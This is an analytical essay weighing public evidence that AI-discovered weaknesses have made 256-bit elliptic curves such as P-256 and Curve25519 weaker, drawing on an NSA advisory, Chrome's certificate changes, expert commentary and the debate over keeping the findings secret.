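Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptography software, published *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) within hours. He went through the NSA's documents clause by clause and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". This would affect P-256 and Curve25519, the latter of which many programs use to agree on keys (as X25519) and to sign data (as Ed25519).

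| What the NSA wrote | What Valsorda inferred |
|---|---|
| Move to post-quantum methods in general. A footnote says that the stricter CNSA 2.0 list is specifically for national security systems | The NSA has no new concern about ML-KEM or ML-DSA |
| AI companies disclosed the discoveries, which are a threat "alongside" quantum computing | The attack probably runs on ordinary computers |
| Check for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, for EdDSA signatures and for pairing-based cryptography | P-256 and Curve25519 are suspect, because all of these mostly use curves of about 256 bits |
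| The same list of examples doesn't mention RSA | RSA may be fine for now |
| Users who need a hybrid can follow a published internet standard | The NSA is in a great hurry, because it used to advise against hybrids |
| Use 3072-bit RSA or P-384 when updating the certificates that others depend on, or 2048-bit RSA for some old systems | These are stopgaps for people leaving 256-bit curves |

The second inference is the strongest. A new quantum method would pose little threat without a machine to run it, and the NSA mentioned no progress towards one. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) later summarised a *New York Times* report that an attacker would not need a quantum computer.

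The clause about hybrids shows that the NSA was in a hurry, but doesn't help identify the weakness. A hybrid combines a post-quantum method with an older one, so an attacker has to break both. The most widely available hybrid pairs ML-KEM with X25519. The NSA could accept this pairing without trusting X25519, as long as it trusted ML-KEM.

Ryan Hurst, who has worked on changes of this kind, was less sure that the list revealed anything. Older NSA guidance had already approved P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3072 bits, so a new advisory that simply copied the approved methods would have left out P-256 and Curve25519 whether or not anyone had discovered an attack. Matishak and Martin also noted that the NSA had not said the listed methods were broken, and that none of them were approved for national security systems anyway.

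Hurst also offered ordinary reasons for the urgency. AI is getting better at mathematics, and the government knows how slowly its systems change. It once gave agencies until December 2009 to add signatures to their internet addresses, and nearly 17 years later, NIST's public scans still found federal addresses without them. A public warning also gives officials something to show suppliers when demanding equipment that can change algorithms. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) noted that a CNSA 2.0 deadline was coming on January 1, which could explain the timing, much as another deadline helped explain the 2015 announcement. These reasons don't account for the companies' discoveries, which Hurst agreed were new.

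Garrett noticed that the NSA was more tolerant of 2048-bit RSA than of P-256, even though P-256 is stronger by the usual estimates. The NSA left RSA keys shorter than 3072 bits out of its examples of things to look for and said that some old systems might still need 2048-bit keys. The old list does not fully explain this difference, because it omits those RSA keys as well as P-256. Garrett suggested that some equipment may support only 2048-bit RSA, whereas nearly everything that supports P-256 may also support P-384. The NSA made similar exceptions for 2048-bit RSA in 2015, so the old policy already had some of this imbalance.

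### Putting numbers on the wording

Likelihood ratios can show how much the advisory's wording should change a reader's confidence that 256-bit elliptic curves are significantly weaker than cryptographers thought. Suppose the reader knows only that AI companies have found a mathematical weakness in some encryption that protects the internet, and that the post-quantum standards are safe. The weakness could be in elliptic curves, in RSA or older Diffie-Hellman, or in something else, so a reasonable starting probability for elliptic curves is one in three, or odds of 1 to 2.

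The chance that the NSA's examples would include the 256-bit curves is perhaps 95% if the claim is true and, based on Hurst's argument, still about 80% if it is false. That gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The leniency towards 2048-bit RSA is slightly stronger evidence, with a chance of perhaps 60% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 2 by both ratios gives odds of 0.9 to 1, or a 47% probability that the claim is true.

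The wording alone raises the probability from 33% to 47%, which is still too low to call "likely". A reader who started at 50% would end at 64%. Valsorda probably had better reasons than these figures reflect, because he knows which methods people use and how the NSA normally writes. But Hurst was right that nobody could tell from the public wording which of them was correct.

### What browsers, companies and markets did

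Browser makers provided stronger evidence. When a browser connects to a bank, it checks that the bank's certificate was signed with an intermediate certificate, which belongs to the company that issues certificates and can vouch for any website. Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting intermediate certificates based on P-256. Garrett calculated on December 4 that the issuing companies effectively had until the end of the following week to switch, because otherwise some certificates they issued would still be in use when Chrome's change took effect.

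Chrome still trusted intermediates that used 2048-bit RSA, which suggests that Google now considered P-256 weaker. It also kept accepting P-256 in the certificates of individual websites, where it no longer trusted 1024-bit RSA. Garrett tentatively concluded that P-256 might now be between the two RSA sizes in strength. By NIST's usual ratings, that would be between about 80 and 112 bits of security instead of 128. The lower limit is uncertain because Google might accept a weaker method for individual websites, where a forged certificate does much less damage than a forged intermediate.

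Google's short deadline was inconvenient and costly for others, so Google probably had a better reason for it than a list resembling the NSA's old one. It had helped write the joint response of eight large technology companies and had its own cryptography research. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also announced a move away from P-256. It may have had private information too, or it may just have followed Google and the NSA.

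Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems. Both companies know what their models found, so the new schedule is good evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously. Outsiders cannot tell from it which method is weak, because the companies would replace RSA and elliptic curves together in either case.

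In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) wrote that an unnamed "reliable source" had told him P-256 was broken and that other things were safe for now. He noted that cryptographers call a method broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the attack in practice. The *New York Times* report also named a version of elliptic-curve cryptography. Wang cites the *Financial Times* for the claim that the discovery does not affect RSA. This conflicts with Prince's advice to assume that it does, though Prince may just have been telling people to replace everything at once.

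Bitcoin also uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, and its price fell sharply after the warning. Traders had read the same announcements as everyone else, so we learn almost nothing new from the fall. An unexplained drop before December 2 would have been much more informative, because somebody might have been trading on the secret.

On December 3, somebody moved 50 bitcoin from each of four wallets untouched since bitcoin's first year, according to a CoinDesk report that Tsai quotes. Activity in a few old wallets is weak evidence of an attack. These coins went to newer, more secure types of address only hours after the warning, so the simplest explanation is that one or more owners were responding to it.

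The table shows how much each signal should raise confidence in the claim about 256-bit curves. A signal gets a multiplier of 1 if an earlier row already covers its information.

| Signal | Likely origin | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's examples include 256-bit curves | The advisory | 1.2 |
| The NSA tolerates 2048-bit RSA in some old systems | The advisory | 1.5 |
| Chrome drops P-256 intermediates but keeps 2048-bit RSA | Probably private information, partly the advisory | 5 |
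| Unnamed sources say elliptic curves are affected | Probably people who know about the private reports | 3 |
| Independent experts interpret the advisory | The advisory again | 1 |
| Cloudflare's chief executive calls the matter urgent | A private briefing, but he names RSA as well | 1 |
| Bitcoin falls and old wallets move | The public warning | 1 |

The multiplier for Chrome would be about 8 if Google had acted without seeing the advisory, and the multiplier for the unnamed sources about 5 if they were clearly independent of each other and of Google. Even with the lower multipliers used here, the odds rise from 0.9:1 to about 13.5:1, a probability of 93%. Bellovin reached a similar conclusion on December 3, but he relied on Valsorda's analysis, so the two shouldn't count as separate findings. Bellovin thought the advice on RSA suggested that AI had made no progress on factoring.

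Nearly everything in the table comes from the NSA's documents or from a small group of people with private information, and both depend on the same discoveries. If Google had misunderstood what the others found, or the unnamed sources were repeating a guess that began with the advisory, the case would be much weaker. Even if the claim is true, these signals are weak evidence of how much an attack would cost.

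### Had the NSA known since 2015?

Wang suspects that the NSA had an expensive but workable attack on 256-bit curves by 2015, used it quietly, and warned the public only after AI had rediscovered it. If so, the United States and its closest intelligence partners could have decrypted selected internet traffic they had recorded, since Curve25519, one of these curves, has long been the default in many browsers and messaging apps.

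The theory starts from the unexplained changes of 2015, when the NSA dropped P-256, brought back RSA and told suppliers not to spend heavily on moving to elliptic curves. Wang adds several newer arguments:

- In 2026 the NSA still offered P-384 as a stopgap. Attacks usually improve, so Wang asks how it could trust the larger curve a few weeks after a surprise discovery. If it had studied the attack for years, it would know.
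- Chrome told certificate companies to leave P-256 but did not make them use RSA, which Wang takes as further confidence in P-384.
- The NSA and GCHQ resisted hybrids that combine elliptic curves with post-quantum methods. They might have thought there was no point in keeping a method they knew to be weak.
- In 2017 NIST announced plans to standardise Curve25519 for government use, and Wang says this never happened.

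He also says that Alfred Menezes now suspects the same thing. Menezes co-wrote the 2015 paper that doubted the NSA could break elliptic curves, so his change of mind carries some weight. But Menezes has no known access to the NSA's secrets and has presumably studied the same public signals.

Most of these arguments have a good alternative explanation. Longer keys normally give more protection, as Bellovin noted, so an agency could decide within weeks that P-384 was good enough for a short time. The NSA's main advice was to stop using elliptic curves and RSA, so it didn't need to be confident that P-384 would last. Chrome may have let certificate companies use P-384 because it was easier for some of them.

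Valsorda thinks the NSA's earlier explanation, that it wanted to keep things simple, is more believable now that the agency has suddenly accepted hybrids. The argument about NIST seems partly wrong, because Valsorda says NIST's specifications include Ed25519, which uses Curve25519.

The theory has to explain why the NSA would leave American banks, companies and much of the government on a curve it knew was weak. The agency might have thought nobody else would find the attack or be able to afford it. That would have been a much bigger gamble than Dual EC, because a foreign mathematician could have found this weakness without any secret number.

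The December announcement is consistent with officials having known about the weakness for 11 years or for two months. Ivezic believes that they expected others to find it soon and decided to protect industry rather than keep an ability that would not stay exclusive for long. They would have faced the same choice in either case, and the pause would also make sense in both.

The discovery should still raise the probability that the NSA knew. Suppose that, before the warning, there was a 20% chance that 256-bit curves had such a weakness and a 10% chance that the NSA had found it by 2015 if it existed. The chance of both would be 2%, close to the starting odds of 1 to 50 used for the 2015 announcement. If the weakness is now 93% likely to exist, the chance of both rises to about 9%, or odds of roughly 1 to 10. The removal of P-256 in 2015 doubles these odds to 1 to 5, or 17%, and the removal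 of unrelated methods at the same time lowers them slightly.

A reasonable estimate is therefore between 10 and 20%. It depends most on the 10% figure for the NSA's chance of finding the weakness, which is little more than a guess. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a determined search could succeed. But they used AI models that the NSA did not have in 2015, and university mathematicians had looked for decades without publishing anything similar. A lead of 11 years would be long, but differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about 16.

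Publishing the attack would help settle the matter. If it was affordable in 2015 for P-256 but not for P-384, the NSA's choice of curves would look much more deliberate. If P-384 is nearly as weak, the theory would be less plausible, because the NSA approved that curve for Top Secret information for years. The theory would also be less plausible if the attack depended on mathematics first published after 2015. If the attack was too expensive in 2015, the NSA couldn't have used it then but might still have known about it. Dated internal documents would be the best evidence, and Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can currently say what the agency knew.

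### The argument over secrecy

According to Reuters, the NSA was considering three kinds of rule. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses with AI, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. If the clearances became compulsory, they would be the strictest US control on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to restrict strong encryption.

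The main argument for secrecy is that replacing encryption takes time. An attacker who reads a published method can start work the same day, while a company has to update software, replace certificates and sometimes buy new hardware. President Trump's order of June 2026 set deadlines for the most important federal systems of 2030 for replacing key-agreement methods and 2031 for replacing digital signatures. The deadline for other federal systems is 2035.

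Secrecy is unlikely to last that long. Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, so a third laboratory could probably do it too. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese AI models were only 90 days behind American ones. Schneier thought telling researchers to stop would help for a few months, until models that anyone can download caught up.

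If Ivezic's sources are right, the laboratory could demonstrate its attack in June 2027 at the earliest. A rival 90 days behind might do so around September, by a rough estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own encryption by then, but most organisations will not have. The rival could easily be slower, because the companies used unreleased models and the 90-day estimate may be based only on released ones. It could also be quicker, because the NSA's warning showed everyone roughly where to look. After NIST announced a flaw in SHA-0 without explaining it, outsiders took about four years to work out an attack, but they had no AI to help them.

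Secrecy also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Hurst and Valsorda both advise people to first upgrade the encryption of traffic that must stay private for years, because a later upgrade won't protect copies an eavesdropper has already made. Signatures are less urgent in that respect, because a signature forged in the future can't be used to impersonate a website in the past.

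The pause may also slow work on defences. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to it, when researchers needed to check whether other methods were safe. If officials classified the research, some cryptographers from outside the United States might be forbidden to see their own work. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But both companies also said they were adding safeguards to their internal and commercial models so that the models would not help with new attacks.

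People who have to replace encryption can't plan properly without knowing what is weak. Garrett gives the example of security chips that keep a computer's private key in hardware. Most chips more than a couple of years old support only 2048-bit RSA, which is slow, and P-256. He estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. Companies should move their keys off these chips if breaking P-256 costs less than that, and should probably leave them there if it costs more. Nobody who knows the cost of breaking P-256 has published it.

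Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will make hasty changes and cause outages. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and thinks NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA. He says people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they talk. This leaves the NSA as the most useful public source, although many cryptographers distrust it because it also breaks encryption.

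Officials could publish more without giving away the method. If they named the affected algorithms and roughly estimated the resources an attack needs, they would answer Garrett's question and settle most of the dispute about the advisory. Naming 256-bit curves would now reveal little, since the advisory, Chrome's deadline and the news reports already point to them. An accurate resource estimate would reveal more, because rivals could use it to judge whether they had found the same attack.

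The proposed first look is slight evidence that the NSA's own models can't already find such weaknesses, because the agency would have less reason to ask for it if they could. But if companies had to report every important finding to the NSA first, the agency could gain a lead in code-breaking without building a better AI model. It would then have to decide each time whether to warn the public about the weakness or use it, and outsiders might not learn that it had faced this choice.
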